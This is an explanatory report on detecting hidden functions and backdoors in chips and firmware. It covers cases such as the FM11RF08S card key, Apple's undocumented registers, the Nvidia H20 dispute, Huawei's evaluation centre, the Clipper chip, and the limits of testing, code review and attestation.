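*MIFARE Classic* (Teuwen, 2024) reports that light testing at the French security company Quarkslab revealed another way to access the FM11RF08S card. The card should accept two login commands, but it responded to 16, and half of those needed a key the customer had never set. Teuwen guessed that this key might be the same throughout the card and used a weakness in the card's encryption to calculate it in about two minutes. The same key worked on every FM11RF08S available for testing.

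Anyone with that key and brief access to a card can read data that the customer has marked unreadable, then recover the customer's keys. In Teuwen's tests, recovering a full set of keys took between 40 seconds and 33 minutes, depending on how the customer had chosen them. Teuwen found these cards in hotels in the United States, Europe and India.

Fudan's previous model, which dates from 2007 or earlier, had a similar function with a different universal key. That key also opened some NXP cards made between 1998 and 2001 and some cards from the German manufacturer Infineon. The function may therefore be left over from an earlier design that Fudan copied. But the 2020 card has a new key, so somebody apparently revisited the function while redesigning the card for better security, and kept it.

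It could still have been for factory testing or for handling returned cards. It was probably not for spotting counterfeits, because Fudan's own app does that with a different key for each card. Fudan is not known to have explained it publicly.

### Registers that no firmware used

The Apple case is the most troubling for anyone who hopes to settle such questions by reading firmware. Operation Triangulation was a spying campaign against iPhones, including those of researchers at the Russian security company Kaspersky. The attack began with an invisible message and required no action from the victim. Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023) reverse-engineered the attack program and found that it exploited four previously unknown flaws in succession.

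Recent iPhones have a hardware barrier around the most sensitive part of memory, meant to protect it even if an attacker controls the rest of the operating system. Attackers bypassed it by writing to certain control registers, which made the chip write any data they chose to any memory address without applying the barrier.

The researchers found no mention of the registers in Apple's hardware description files, its published source code, the core of its operating system or the firmware of its other processors. Neighbouring addresses suggested that the registers belonged to the small processor that manages the graphics unit, and that processor crashed when the researchers accessed them. Its firmware was unencrypted, but the researchers found nothing about the registers there either. They then traced activity on a Mac whose chip had the same feature and found that macOS did not use it.

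Kaspersky found this function by catching someone else using it. An inspector with all of Apple's firmware could have missed it, because it was in the hardware and no program called it.

Views of the hidden function's purpose also changed. Each write had to include a 20-bit check value, which Larin and colleagues first thought was a crude lock. In January 2024 the hardware expert Hector Martin recognised it as an error-correcting code, the kind used to repair flipped bits in memory. This suggests that the function was meant for testing the processor's cache (its small, fast working memory), and so is more likely to be a debugging feature than a backdoor.

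Nobody has explained publicly how the attackers learned to use the function. They may have experimented, or Apple may have revealed the details by accident. An insider could also have told them, in which case the function would have worked as a backdoor whatever its designers intended. Russia's government blamed the campaign on the United States, and Apple denied the claims, according to The Record's *Spyware attack chain used previously unknown iPhone hardware feature, report says*. Apple blocked software from reaching the registers after Kaspersky reported the attack, but it obscured the labels in its fix, so the researchers still could not tell what some of the registers were for.

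The attackers could exploit deliberate features and mistakes alike. Besides the registers, they used an undocumented font instruction from the early 1990s, a debugging feature in Apple's JavaScript software and an ordinary arithmetic mistake.

### Why testing cannot prove absence

The access card's hidden function was discovered because the card responded to commands it should have ignored, and the ProASIC3 function prompted for a key. A more careful designer would make the chip respond to a wrong value exactly as if the function did not exist.

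Suppose a function activates only when the chip receives one secret 64-bit value. There are 2^64 possible values, or about 1.8 × 10^19, and on average a search finds the right one halfway through. At a billion tries a second, the average search takes

2^63 ÷ 10^9 ≈ 9.2 × 10^9 seconds ≈ 292 years

A real chip would probably handle far fewer than a billion tries a second. At a million a second, an inspector would need a thousand chips working in parallel to match that rate. Each extra bit doubles the number of values to test, so a designer can offset any increase in testing speed by choosing a longer value.

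A clean result is therefore very little evidence that a chip has no such function. If an inspector starts out thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that it has one, a year of failed tries at a billion a second should lower that estimate only to 9.98 per cent, because the search will have covered just 0.17 per cent of the possible values.

That calculation assumes the inspector knows which command to send and would notice if it worked. The function might also require the chip to be in an unusual state, or wait until a certain date. Skorobogatov and Woods point out that a function designed to leak information rather than take control can escape a test that compares the chip's answers with the expected ones. Even taking one chip apart could miss a function that only a few chips contain.

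Choosing test inputs more carefully helps, but it can still miss hidden functions. *Breaking the x86 ISA* (Domas, 2017) discusses earlier tests that gave large numbers of instructions to emulators and hypervisors, and notes that no known approach had focused on the processor hardware itself. An x86 instruction can be up to 15 bytes long, which allows about 10^36 combinations. Random instructions covered these poorly and missed complicated ones. Instructions based on the published manual gave better coverage but could not reveal undocumented instructions.

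### What can be proved

Someone who reads the code has a much better chance of finding a hidden function, because the firmware has to compare the incoming value with something. If the code stores only a fingerprint of the secret value, the reader could not learn the value but could still see the comparison. In a large program, however, it is hard to be sure of having found every such comparison.

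No automatic tool can do this perfectly for all programs. In 1953, the American logician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about properties of a program's behavior, as opposed to its code. He proved that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single method can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program has it.

No method can detect every hidden off-switch without error. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no method can tell for every program whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a perfect detector existed. For any program P, one could write a new program that first runs P, sealed off from the chip's controls, and then switches the chip off if P stops. The new program has a working off-switch only if P eventually stops, so the detector could determine whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

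Rice's theorem rules out a method that works on every program, but it doesn't rule out proving something about a particular program, especially a simple one. For example, the part of an AI chip's firmware that answers a location check receives a random 256-bit number *n* and should return the signature Sign(*k*, *n*), where *k* is the chip's private key. A vendor could write this as a short routine in which every loop runs a fixed number of times.

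A proof tool can treat *n* as a symbol for any value, follow every path through the routine and prove that the reply is Sign(*k*, *n*) in all 2^256 cases. If the routine had an extra branch that returned *k* for one secret value of *n*, the proof would fail on that branch, which testing would almost certainly never reach. Many signature schemes also use a random number, so the proof would have to cover how the chip chooses it. Otherwise a vendor could use that choice to leak *k* a few bits at a time.

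A tool may also be unable to reach a verdict, and this is acceptable if the buyer can refuse whatever it fails to verify. The vendor then has to write firmware simple enough to check. (Strictly speaking, the theorem assumes unlimited memory, which no chip has. In principle an inspector could go through every state of a real chip, but a single kilobyte of memory already has 2^8192 of them.)

The hard part of such a proof is specifying everything the firmware is allowed to do. To rule out a hidden off-switch, someone would have to state a rule such as "the chip stops only when its licence has expired", then prove that all the code that can stop the chip follows it. This may be feasible for a small, isolated component, but it is a much bigger task for a 34-megabyte program such as GSP-RM. A proof that covered only the firmware would also have missed the Apple registers, because they were part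 of the hardware.

### The Nvidia H20 dispute

In 2025 a government made this type of accusation about the H20, a weaker AI chip for data centres that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. In April the US government started requiring an export licence for the chip, which Nvidia expected to cost it up to $5.5 billion that quarter. In July, after Washington promised to lift the restriction, Nvidia announced that it would resume sales.

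On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over what it called "backdoor security risks" in the H20. It told the company to explain those risks and submit supporting documents. Its statement cited Chinese laws on cybersecurity, data security and the protection of personal information (TRT World, 2025).

As evidence, the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for exported chips to have tracking and location functions. It also said American AI experts had "revealed" that Nvidia's technologies for tracking, location and remote shutdown were mature. The quoted statement did not name the experts, identify such a function in the H20 or describe a test of one.

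This was weak evidence that the chip already had such functions. If anything, lawmakers who want to require location checks probably believe that existing chips don't offer them, or don't offer them reliably. A technology can also be mature without being installed in a particular chip. Nvidia's data centre chips have signed firmware and private keys, which a vendor could use to build a location check, but their presence doesn't show that the vendor has built one.

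The regulator's worry was still reasonable. Even if an owner were certain that the current firmware contained no tracking, the vendor could add it in a later update. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), estimates that a firmware update for location checks would cost under $1 million, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers that would measure the delays.

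Nvidia denied the accusation. Its fullest public answer, the blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, says that Nvidia's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". The post does not mention China or the H20, and much of it is addressed to the American policymakers who had proposed such controls.

It argues that hackers who gained control of a built-in switch could disable hospitals' scanners, air-traffic systems and everything else that relies on the chips. It calls such a switch a single point of failure, contrary to the usual practice of using several independent safeguards. It also cites the Clipper chip, an American encryption chip of the 1990s with built-in government access, as a precedent for the loss of trust it expects. It compares a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

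The post accepts features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, on the grounds that they are optional software the user controls. This distinction matters to owners, but it is less clear in firmware, which the vendor can change after the sale, like software, but the owner cannot remove or replace. The owner may therefore have no more control over firmware than over the chip's circuits.

The argument against building kill switches is stronger than the evidence that none exist. The post recommends independent validation as good security practice but does not cite an independent review of the H20 or any other chip. Nvidia has strong commercial reasons to avoid a backdoor, since proof of one could destroy its sales abroad. It would have the same reasons to deny a backdoor that existed, so its denial does little to reassure someone who already distrusts the company. Even an honest company can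 be wrong about what its chips contain, especially if it bought parts of the design from others.

CSIS describes the dispute as an early example of chip security features provoking a diplomatic and commercial backlash. It mentions no technical finding by the regulator or by Nvidia. Meanwhile, the Chip Security Act, the American proposal that helped prompt the summons, came close to becoming law.

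The tracking software that Nvidia will require some foreign cloud customers to run is not optional, unlike the kind that the blog post defended.

### What evidence could have settled it

The regulator could have proved its case with a single example. If it had shown an H20 shutting down on a remote command, or sending its location, other owners could have repeated the test, as PC owners could with Intel's undocumented mode. The unnamed American experts could have helped by identifying the function they had in mind. A lack of any such example would count only slightly in Nvidia's favour, because a state that found a real off-switch might prefer to study it in secret.

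Nvidia had the harder task of proving that its chips had no hidden functions. The documents the regulator demanded could have explained known functions, but a company that had hidden a function would also leave it out of the documents. Complete source code for every processor on the chip would have been much better evidence, if Nvidia had also provided reproducible builds and chips to test. The regulator could then have looked for any code able to stop the arithmetic units or send data out. But this would not have ruled out functions hidden in the hardware, and Nvidia would have had to show its most valuable secrets to a government that supports its Chinese competitors.

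Chinese owners could also have reduced the risk without finding out whether the chips had hidden functions. As CSIS notes, advanced chips have no network connection of their own, and some data centres have no link to the internet. An H20 in such a data centre could not report its location to anyone outside or receive a remote command. An owner with an ordinary connection could record everything the server sent and look for messages that no known program explained, but this would not reveal a function that sent nothing until triggered.

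Isolation doesn't protect against a switch that works without a connection. The chip could stop on a certain date, after a certain number of hours, or when it processed data containing a secret pattern. The owner could also introduce a new function by installing an update, even in an isolated building. Refusing all updates would prevent that, but it would also leave known security flaws unfixed.

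## Reviews carried out with the vendor's cooperation

Nvidia could have given the Chinese regulator better evidence by letting a reviewer read its firmware. Other vendors have allowed this in ways that differ in what the reviewer receives and what the public learns.

| Reviewer | What the reviewer usually receives | What the public usually learns |
|---|---|---|
| Certification laboratory | Design documents, test units and some or all of the source code | A certificate and a short description of the product |
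| Hired security firm | Source code, test devices and help from the vendor's engineers | Whatever the vendor chooses to release |
| Large customer's engineers | Source code, private documents and regular contact with the designers | A technical report, if both companies agree |
| Government reading room | Source code to read on machines the vendor controls | Very little, because officials report to their own government |
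| Anyone, after a public release | Only the source code the vendor publishes | Anything a reader finds and decides to share |

Microsoft has let governments examine Windows source code since 2003, partly in dedicated centres. Cure53's *Pentest Report CrypTech* illustrates the access a hired firm can ask for. In September 2018 the firm's testers spent two weeks on an open-source device that protects cryptographic keys. They received all the relevant source code, several test devices and guided walkthroughs. They also read the hardware design, where a reviewer might find something like Apple's undocumented registers, which no firmware used.

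### The Clipper chip

The US government proposed the Clipper chip in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls. The NSA had designed the chip's encryption algorithm, Skipjack, and kept it secret. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, so that police with legal authority could decrypt a suspect's calls.

To reassure the public, the government let five experts from outside the NSA examine Skipjack. In an interim report in July 1993, they found no significant risk that anyone could break it by a shortcut, and concluded that its strength did not depend on secrecy. Skipjack's key was 80 bits long, 24 bits longer than that of DES, the usual standard at the time. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, it would take 36 years (24 × 1.5) for trying every Skipjack key to become as cheap as trying every DES key was in 1993.

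This judgement has held up fairly well. The government published Skipjack in 1998, and cryptographers soon found an attack on 31 of its 32 rounds of scrambling, but no practical attack on all 32.

The flaw was in the protocol around the algorithm. Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories described it in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), after experimenting with a test card and without seeing Skipjack. Each encrypted conversation came with a 128-bit block that let the government recover its key. The receiving chip would decrypt the conversation only if the block's checksum was correct, but the checksum had only 16 bits, so a random block would pass about once in 2^16 (65,536) tries. At roughly 38 milliseconds a try, finding a block that the chip accepted but the government could not use took about 42 minutes on average.

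The five experts missed this because their interim report covered only the algorithm. They planned to cover the rest of the system in a later report. An AI chip vendor could likewise obtain an accurate, favourable report on the signature algorithm in its location checks even if the firmware around it had a serious flaw.

### Britain's Huawei centre

A much longer review concerned telephone networks. British operators bought a lot of equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, and the government wanted to manage the risk. Under an agreement with the government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010.

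Huawei owned the centre, but the centre's staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. The centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, chaired the centre's oversight board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. The accountancy firm Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence every year, but not the quality of its testing (HCSEC Oversight Board, 2019).

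The centre completed 27 product evaluations in 2017, 39 in 2018, 42 in 2019 and 24 in 2020, when the pandemic limited access to the building. In 2018 it reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to the operators.

Some of the worst findings concerned software for a 4G base station. One release contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different versions. The next release had six copies but still included code with ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating from 2006. Huawei's programmers had also given unsafe memory operations the names of safe ones. The board suspected that some developers were hiding bad practice instead of correcting it.

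The NCSC blamed poor engineering and did not believe the defects came from Chinese state interference. Its staff knew the code well, so the judgement deserves some weight. But several hundred accidental flaws would also make a deliberate one easier to hide.

The centre's discoveries did not make Huawei much better at avoiding flaws. In 2019 the centre found critical vulnerabilities in equipment for fixed-line networks, and Huawei repaired them on time. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board (2020), however, the repair added a command that switched off some of the product's other defences. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) says that Huawei fixed everything the centre reported in 2020 but made "no overall improvement" towards the quality the NCSC expected.

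US sanctions also made the centre's work harder. They delayed deliveries of its testing tools and led Huawei to replace American components, so the centre had to analyse new hardware. In July 2020 the NCSC advised operators to stop buying certain Huawei products because it was concerned it could no longer provide enough assurance about some of them. The public reports later stopped for a time. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* reports that nearly two years passed after the 2021 edition without another, although the centre was still working.

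### Matching the source to the shipped file

For much of this period the centre could not be sure that it was reading the source code of the products in British networks. It first tried to check in 2011, but the team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending it only part of the code. In December 2016 Huawei promised the full code, and it finished resending it in 2017, three months before the December deadline. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's 2018 report, every new package contained more code than the one it replaced.

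The simplest check is a reproducible build, in which the inspector compiles the vendor's source code and compares the result with the vendor's file, but the two often differ for innocent reasons. Reproducible Builds (2019), a newsletter from a project that promotes the practice, gives build dates in directory names and random values in precompiled libraries as two examples from the Linux distribution Debian. Debian's developers therefore record the tools and settings used for each build so that others can recreate the same conditions. If the firmware is signed, the inspector also has to leave the signature out of the comparison, because only the vendor has the key to produce it.

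The British centre aimed for a looser standard called binary equivalence, which allowed the two files to differ as long as somebody could easily explain every difference. Huawei and the centre chose four products for a trial in 2017, but by the end of the year they could repeatably build only one. No British operator could install the version they built, because it depended on other software versions that the operators' networks did not have.

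The centre traced the problem to how Huawei compiled its software. Some build machines contained leftovers from earlier jobs. Some compilers were long out of date and could produce different results from the same source. Components with the same version number had different contents.

By the end of 2019 the centre had verified eight product builds, but the board still described the work as "a bespoke project", separate from Huawei's normal process. Huawei met the standard for eight builds in 2020, nearly ten years after the first attempt, and promised to meet it from that December for every official release sold to British operators. A buyer of AI chips would do better to require reproducible builds in the contract than to ask for them after delivery.

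A match shows only that the inspectors have been reading the right program. As the board pointed out, it does not show how good the code is.

### When the compiler is the problem

Even a perfect match leaves a loophole, which Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler is itself a compiled program. An attacker could alter its binary so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the login program. The attacker could also make it recognise its own source code and add both changes to any new copy of the compiler.

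The attacker can then delete every trace from the compiler's source code. Anyone who compiles that clean source with the altered compiler gets another altered compiler. If a vendor and an inspector both use an altered compiler to build a chip's firmware, their files will match and both will contain the backdoor.

David A. Wheeler, an American computer scientist, developed a way to detect this, called diverse double-compiling, in a 2005 paper and a 2009 doctoral thesis. Let *A* be the suspect compiler's binary, *s* its source code and *T* a compiler from an unrelated supplier. The inspector does three things:

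1. Compile *s* with *T*, which gives a new compiler *B*.
2. Compile *s* again with *B*, which gives *C*.
3. Compare *C* with *A*.

*B* and *A* will contain different instructions, because *T* translates source code in its own way. But if *A* contains no hidden trick, both implement *s*, so they should produce the same output from the same input. If *A* was originally built by compiling *s* with *A* itself, *C* should therefore equal *A* bit for bit. A trick hidden in *A* would be missing from *C*, and the two would not match, unless *T* contained the same trick.

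The method requires a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input, which several of Huawei's did not. It also requires a second compiler that can handle *s*. This could be a problem for the firmware Nvidia writes in SPARK, because SPARK is based on Ada, which has few independent compilers.

Thompson's attack is unlikely while firmware is closed, because a vendor that wanted a hidden function could simply write it into the source. The attack matters more once the source is published, because people will look there first for hidden functions.

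### Google's reviews of AMD and Intel

Google has carried out the most relevant published reviews, of firmware that does a similar job to the security firmware in AI chips. It rents out encrypted virtual machines that rely on AMD and Intel processors for their protection, so it wanted to know whether that protection worked. Both companies gave Google source code and access to their engineers.

| | AMD security processor, published 2022 | Intel TDX 1.0, published 2023 | Intel TDX 1.5, published 2026 |
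|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Several months | Nine months | Five months |
| Could Google test the hardware? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Main exclusions | Physical attacks and known limits of the memory encryption | Microcode, the hardware design and a closed component called MCHECK | MCHECK, an unfinished migration program and some indirect leaks |
| Results | 19 vulnerabilities | 10 confirmed security issues and 5 extra safeguards | 5 vulnerabilities and 35 other weaknesses, bugs and improvements |

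*AMD Secure Processor for Confidential Computing Security Review* (Cohen, Forshaw and colleagues, 2022) describes methods that would have been very hard to use on the binary alone. The reviewers adapted the firmware's encryption code to run on an ordinary computer, with tools that stop a program when it accesses memory it shouldn't. They then tested it with Wycheproof, a collection of test cases based on known cryptographic mistakes. One case made the code that checks signatures write 24 bytes past the end of a buffer.

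They also plugged in a programmable card that imitated a malicious device. The security processor's memory accesses followed the same routing rules as other traffic, and the firmware did not detect when an address led to a device instead of ordinary memory. The card could therefore feed the processor false data and switch on debugging for a protected virtual machine. AMD changed the firmware to check that the routing was locked and that each address led to ordinary memory.

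Despite these flaws, Cohen and colleagues concluded that the firmware met "a high security bar". The review led AMD to fix one routing flaw, but four years later Schlüter and colleagues exploited a similar one in *FABRICKED*.

Intel's TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) does roughly the same job as AMD's SEV-SNP. Its main component is the TDX module, a signed program that runs in a protected mode of the main processor. *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) Security Review* (Aktas, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) considered 81 possible routes of attack. The most serious flaw it found could have let untrusted code run in a privileged mode and compromise every protected virtual machine on the computer. Intel fixed the problems before selling the processors widely, which is a strong argument for reviewing firmware before release.

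Google could not read MCHECK, which checks the computer's memory configuration before TDX starts. Intel delivers it encrypted inside a microcode update. A flaw in MCHECK could undermine everything that starts afterwards. Aktas and colleagues therefore described parts of their review as "based on trust". Intel later published the source code they had read, but MCHECK was still unavailable for the next review.

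That review covered version 1.5, whose main new feature lets a cloud company move a running virtual machine from one computer to another. Microsoft had already examined that version. Intel describes several months of joint work on the design and code before release, ending with a hackathon, and its technical summary lists six vulnerabilities. The code was already public when Google started, according to Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies*.

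Google nevertheless found five more vulnerabilities in the version customers were using. The worst, described in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026), gave the operator of the receiving computer full access to a protected virtual machine. The TDX module checked each setting as it arrived but did not recheck them all at the end, so the operator could use another function in between to mark the virtual machine as open to debugging. The review lasted five months, according to CRN's trade-press article *Intel*.

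The team also used Google's Gemini models to look for one type of flaw, in which a processor leaks data while running instructions that may turn out not to be needed. The models examined 97 functions in about five hours and produced around 200 reports. People then took three days to narrow these to 16 serious candidates. Intel had already dealt with nine, two would not work on existing hardware, and five were new. Most reports were duplicates or mistakes, but the exercise found three of the review's five vulnerabilities in a few days. The models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

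Google's AMD and Intel reviews up to 2023 found more than 30 published vulnerabilities and other confirmed issues, according to its researchers' slides, *Securing the Unseen*. Both vendors had capable security teams, so outside reviewers with source code can clearly find flaws that such teams have missed. But these reviews mainly looked for mistakes that an attacker could exploit, so they might not have counted a locked function that worked as its designers intended.

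### Certificates and short reports

Few chip buyers have Google's resources or bargaining power, so many rely on certificates. FIPS 140-3 is the US standard for products that encrypt data or handle keys. An accredited laboratory examines the design and source code and tests the product. The US and Canadian governments then issue the certificate. The public can read the certificate and a "security policy" that describes the product, but not the laboratory's full report.

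The standard covers, for example, whether the product uses approved algorithms correctly and protects its keys, but not whether a chip contains an off-switch. A GPU with an off-switch could therefore pass without any deception by the vendor.

Common Criteria, an international scheme, is more flexible. The vendor writes a list of security claims, and a laboratory checks them in as much depth as the chosen level requires. From the fourth of seven levels up, the laboratory reads at least some of the source code. The claims and a summary of the results are normally public. A high level means the laboratory checked the claims more thoroughly, but those claims may cover little that matters to the buyer.

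Certified products can also have serious flaws. In 2017 researchers discovered that an encryption library in chips from the German manufacturer Infineon generated weak keys. Some of the affected products had certificates under FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the US standard, and some had Common Criteria certificates at the fifth level. Estonia had to replace the security certificates on hundreds of thousands of identity cards.

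In 2023, the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data centre equipment, started a programme that is closer to what a chip owner needs, called SAFE (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement). The vendor hires a security company from an approved list and gives it the firmware's source code. The vendor receives the full findings, and the public gets a short signed report with the firmware's version and fingerprint, the scope of the review and any unfixed vulnerabilities.

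The fingerprint is the most useful part, because an owner can compare it with the one a chip reports through attestation. However, outsiders cannot judge the quality of the review from the short report, and the vendor chooses and pays the reviewers.

It is unconfirmed whether any of Nvidia's GPU security firmware has been reviewed under one of these schemes. Nvidia's blog post denying backdoors cited no such review, although one would have supported its case. A relevant certificate or SAFE report would have to cover the right processor (such as the FSP, which starts first on Hopper chips) and the firmware version that customers run. A certificate for a network card or for encryption software in the driver would provide no information about the FSP.

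### Trade secrets and help for attackers

Vendors object that reviewers could leak trade secrets. Huawei dealt with this risk by approving the British centre's new building as suitable to hold all its source code. The oversight board also considered Huawei's requests to keep commercially sensitive matters out of the board's public reports, as long as the board could still report the risks to the country.

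AMD and Intel showed their code to Google, which designs its own chips. Both later published much of that code, so they evidently thought they could bear the commercial cost. They were more protective of the layers underneath. A review of an AI chip may need those layers too, but the vendor could let one group of reviewers read them in a secure building without publishing anything.

The second objection is that source code helps attackers. It certainly helps people find flaws, and Google's results would be hard to explain otherwise. But the worst flaw in TDX 1.5 was in code that anyone could read, and Google found no evidence that anyone had used the five vulnerabilities against its customers. This is only modest evidence that publishing the code was safe, because attackers can work without leaving traces. Intel distributed corrected versions between September and December 2025, and Google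 published details of the vulnerabilities in February 2026.

The risk is greater when the reviewer is a government. The British centre normally reported flaws to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. In rare cases of national importance, it could delay giving Huawei the full details so that Britain could protect itself first, as it did in 2019. The delay made sense for British networks, but Huawei's customers elsewhere had to wait longer for a repair while part of a foreign intelligence agency knew about the flaw.

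A vendor therefore has good reason to worry about giving its source code only to a rival state. It could reduce the danger by requiring reviewers to report every flaw to it immediately, or by letting laboratories from several countries read the same code. Neither would stop a dishonest reviewer from hiding a flaw they found.

### What a clean report says about the next version

A clean report can be much better evidence than testing from outside. Suppose a regulator starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that a chip's firmware contains a hidden off-switch, and thinks a review of the full source would find one 80 per cent of the time. If the reviewers find nothing, the suspicion should fall to

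(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2.2%

Trying secret values at random for a year lowered the same suspicion only to 9.98 per cent. The 80 per cent is an assumption, and it should be far lower if the reviewers could not read part of the code or were looking only for accidental flaws.

The result also applies only to the version the reviewers read. Intel added 34,862 lines to the TDX module between versions 1.0 and 1.5, including about 8,000 lines of tables and definitions. In 2019 Britain's four operators were using five versions of the same Huawei 5G base station, and the centre had to analyse each of them.

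Reviewing only the new code would be risky. The worst flaw in TDX 1.5 arose because an older function for setting up a virtual machine could interrupt a new way of doing so. When the older function failed, it sometimes left a setting changed, which was probably harmless if no other set-up was under way. A reviewer who had approved the older function in version 1.0 would have had to reconsider it in 1.5, even if Intel had not changed its code.

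Still, the second review can build on the first. Swidowski and colleagues compared the two versions and noticed that Intel had corrected a small mistake in a routine that clears memory. They searched for the same mistake elsewhere and found it in several places. Reviewers who keep their access, test machines and notes can probably check an update much faster than newcomers, and AI models can do some of the repeated reading.

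A clean report on one version is therefore a reason to expect competent work from the vendor, but it is weak evidence that the next version contains no new hidden function, because a vendor that meant to add one could wait until the review was over. To rule this out, the owner would need the new source code, a reproducible build and a fresh review before installing each update. These steps would also delay security fixes, so the vendor would have to give reviewers urgent fixes early, and the owner would sometimes have to choose between keeping a known flaw and installing code that nobody outside the vendor had read.

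## What attestation proves, and what it takes on trust

A firmware review is useful to a chip's owner only if the chip is running the version the reviewers read. The owner can check this through attestation. A regulator can also use attestation to check that an exported chip still runs the firmware that responds to location checks. On Nvidia's chips, nearly everything that goes into attestation comes from Nvidia.

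### From a fused secret to a verdict

Gu and colleagues also reconstructed how attestation works on the H100. It begins in the factory, which burns a unique private key, called the Device Identity Key, into each GPU's fuses. Nvidia also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU.

The chip uses a second key, the Attestation Key, to sign its reports. It derives this key by mixing the fused secret with the fingerprints of certain firmware. In outline,

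attestation key = *f* (fused secret, firmware fingerprints)

where *f* is a function that scrambles its inputs so thoroughly that changing one bit of the firmware produces an unrelated key. Altered firmware therefore cannot sign with the key that belongs to the original. The chip uses its identity key to sign a certificate for the new key, which links the two.

The verifier then does the following:

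1. It collects five certificates. Two come from the GPU and cover the attestation key and the identity key. The other three come from the driver and lead up to Nvidia's root certificate, which vouches for all the rest.
2. It discards the root certificate it received and uses its own stored copy. Otherwise, an attacker who controlled the driver could supply a complete but false chain.
3. It checks the signature on each certificate and asks an online Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of them.
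4. It requests the report and checks the signature. The report contains 64 records, each with the fingerprint of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. A separate block gives the versions of the driver and of the GPU's start-up firmware.
5. It uses those version numbers to download reference manifests from Nvidia, which are signed lists of the permitted fingerprints, and compares them with the report.

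If any fingerprint differs, the GPU fails. If they all match, the customer can put the GPU to work.

| What the verifier needs | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Proof that the chip is genuine | Keys and certificates that Nvidia issued |
| Notice of any revoked certificates | Nvidia's online certificate service |
| Fingerprints of the chip's firmware | Nvidia's closed firmware, running on the chip |
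| Fingerprints to compare them with | Nvidia's reference manifests |

Passing attestation is good evidence that a genuine Nvidia chip has loaded the firmware that Nvidia named for that version. Attestation should fail if the owner has edited the firmware to remove a licence check, or if an intruder has installed a spying program. This is useful because the verifier may be on another continent and have no reason to trust anyone on site.

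A fingerprint only identifies a file, so passing attestation doesn't show what the firmware does. If Nvidia shipped a version with a hidden off-switch, Nvidia's manifest would list that version's fingerprint and the GPU would pass. The fingerprints also would not normally change if an attacker exploited a flaw in the firmware after the chip had loaded it.

A verifier can avoid relying on Nvidia to run the comparison. Nvidia's command-line tool runs it on the verifier's own computer by default, but the tool still needs reference manifests and revocation notices, normally from Nvidia. The verifier can instead send the evidence to the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service, which returns a signed verdict. Intel has its own attestation service, but it forwards GPU evidence to Nvidia's service and issues no result if that service is unavailable.

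When someone uses the remote service, Nvidia also collects their IP address and the GPU's unique identity, according to its *Introduction* to the service, and deletes them when it no longer needs them for running the service, security or troubleshooting. Even an owner who checks a chip because of worries about tracking therefore tells Nvidia which chip it is and, unless they disguise their IP address, often roughly where the request came from.

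### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has begun to use attestation for something close to governance. In December 2025, it announced an optional software service, later named Fleet Intelligence, for data centre operators to track power use, hot spots and failing parts. In the announcement, Nvidia repeated its denial that its GPUs contain tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors.

Nvidia later made enrolment in the service a requirement for some companies. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported, citing Bloomberg, that computing providers in the region had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips. On 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to neoclouds outside the United States, which are specialist cloud companies that rent out computing power on AI chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet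 Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported that Nvidia described the aim as helping to combat "possible smuggling and diversion" and said it would also keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

The operator installs a program called an agent on each server. The agent collects readings from the GPUs and sends them to Nvidia's cloud service. It also runs an integrity check daily or on demand. For this check, the agent requests signed evidence from the GPU and passes it to the remote attestation service. The service compares the evidence with Nvidia's manifests and returns a pass or a fail, which the operator sees on a dashboard.

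Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that customers can audit it. An operator can see what the agent sends by reading the code or by saving a sample of the output and inspecting it. This largely addresses the concern that the agent might leak the operator's work. It is less helpful to someone who doubts the firmware, because the published program mostly carries messages between a closed chip and a closed service. The agent is also not entirely open, since Nvidia's *RPM Installation* guide lists a package whose name ends in "proprietary" among the components it requires.

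A regulator has a different concern, because the agent runs on the operator's computer. The operator can stop it, remove its credentials or, since the source is public, run an edited version. An edited agent could not forge the GPU's signature, but Nvidia mentions a chip signature only for the integrity evidence, so the agent might falsify the other readings.

Location is the weakest part, although it is the reason for the new requirement. Operators sort their machines into "compute zones", which can stand for a data centre, a state or a country. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, a new machine appears as unassigned until the operator puts it in a zone. Nvidia's *Usage* page says the operator can also enter a zone when enrolling the agent and overwrite it later. The zone is therefore whatever the operator reports, and an integrity pass does not confirm it.

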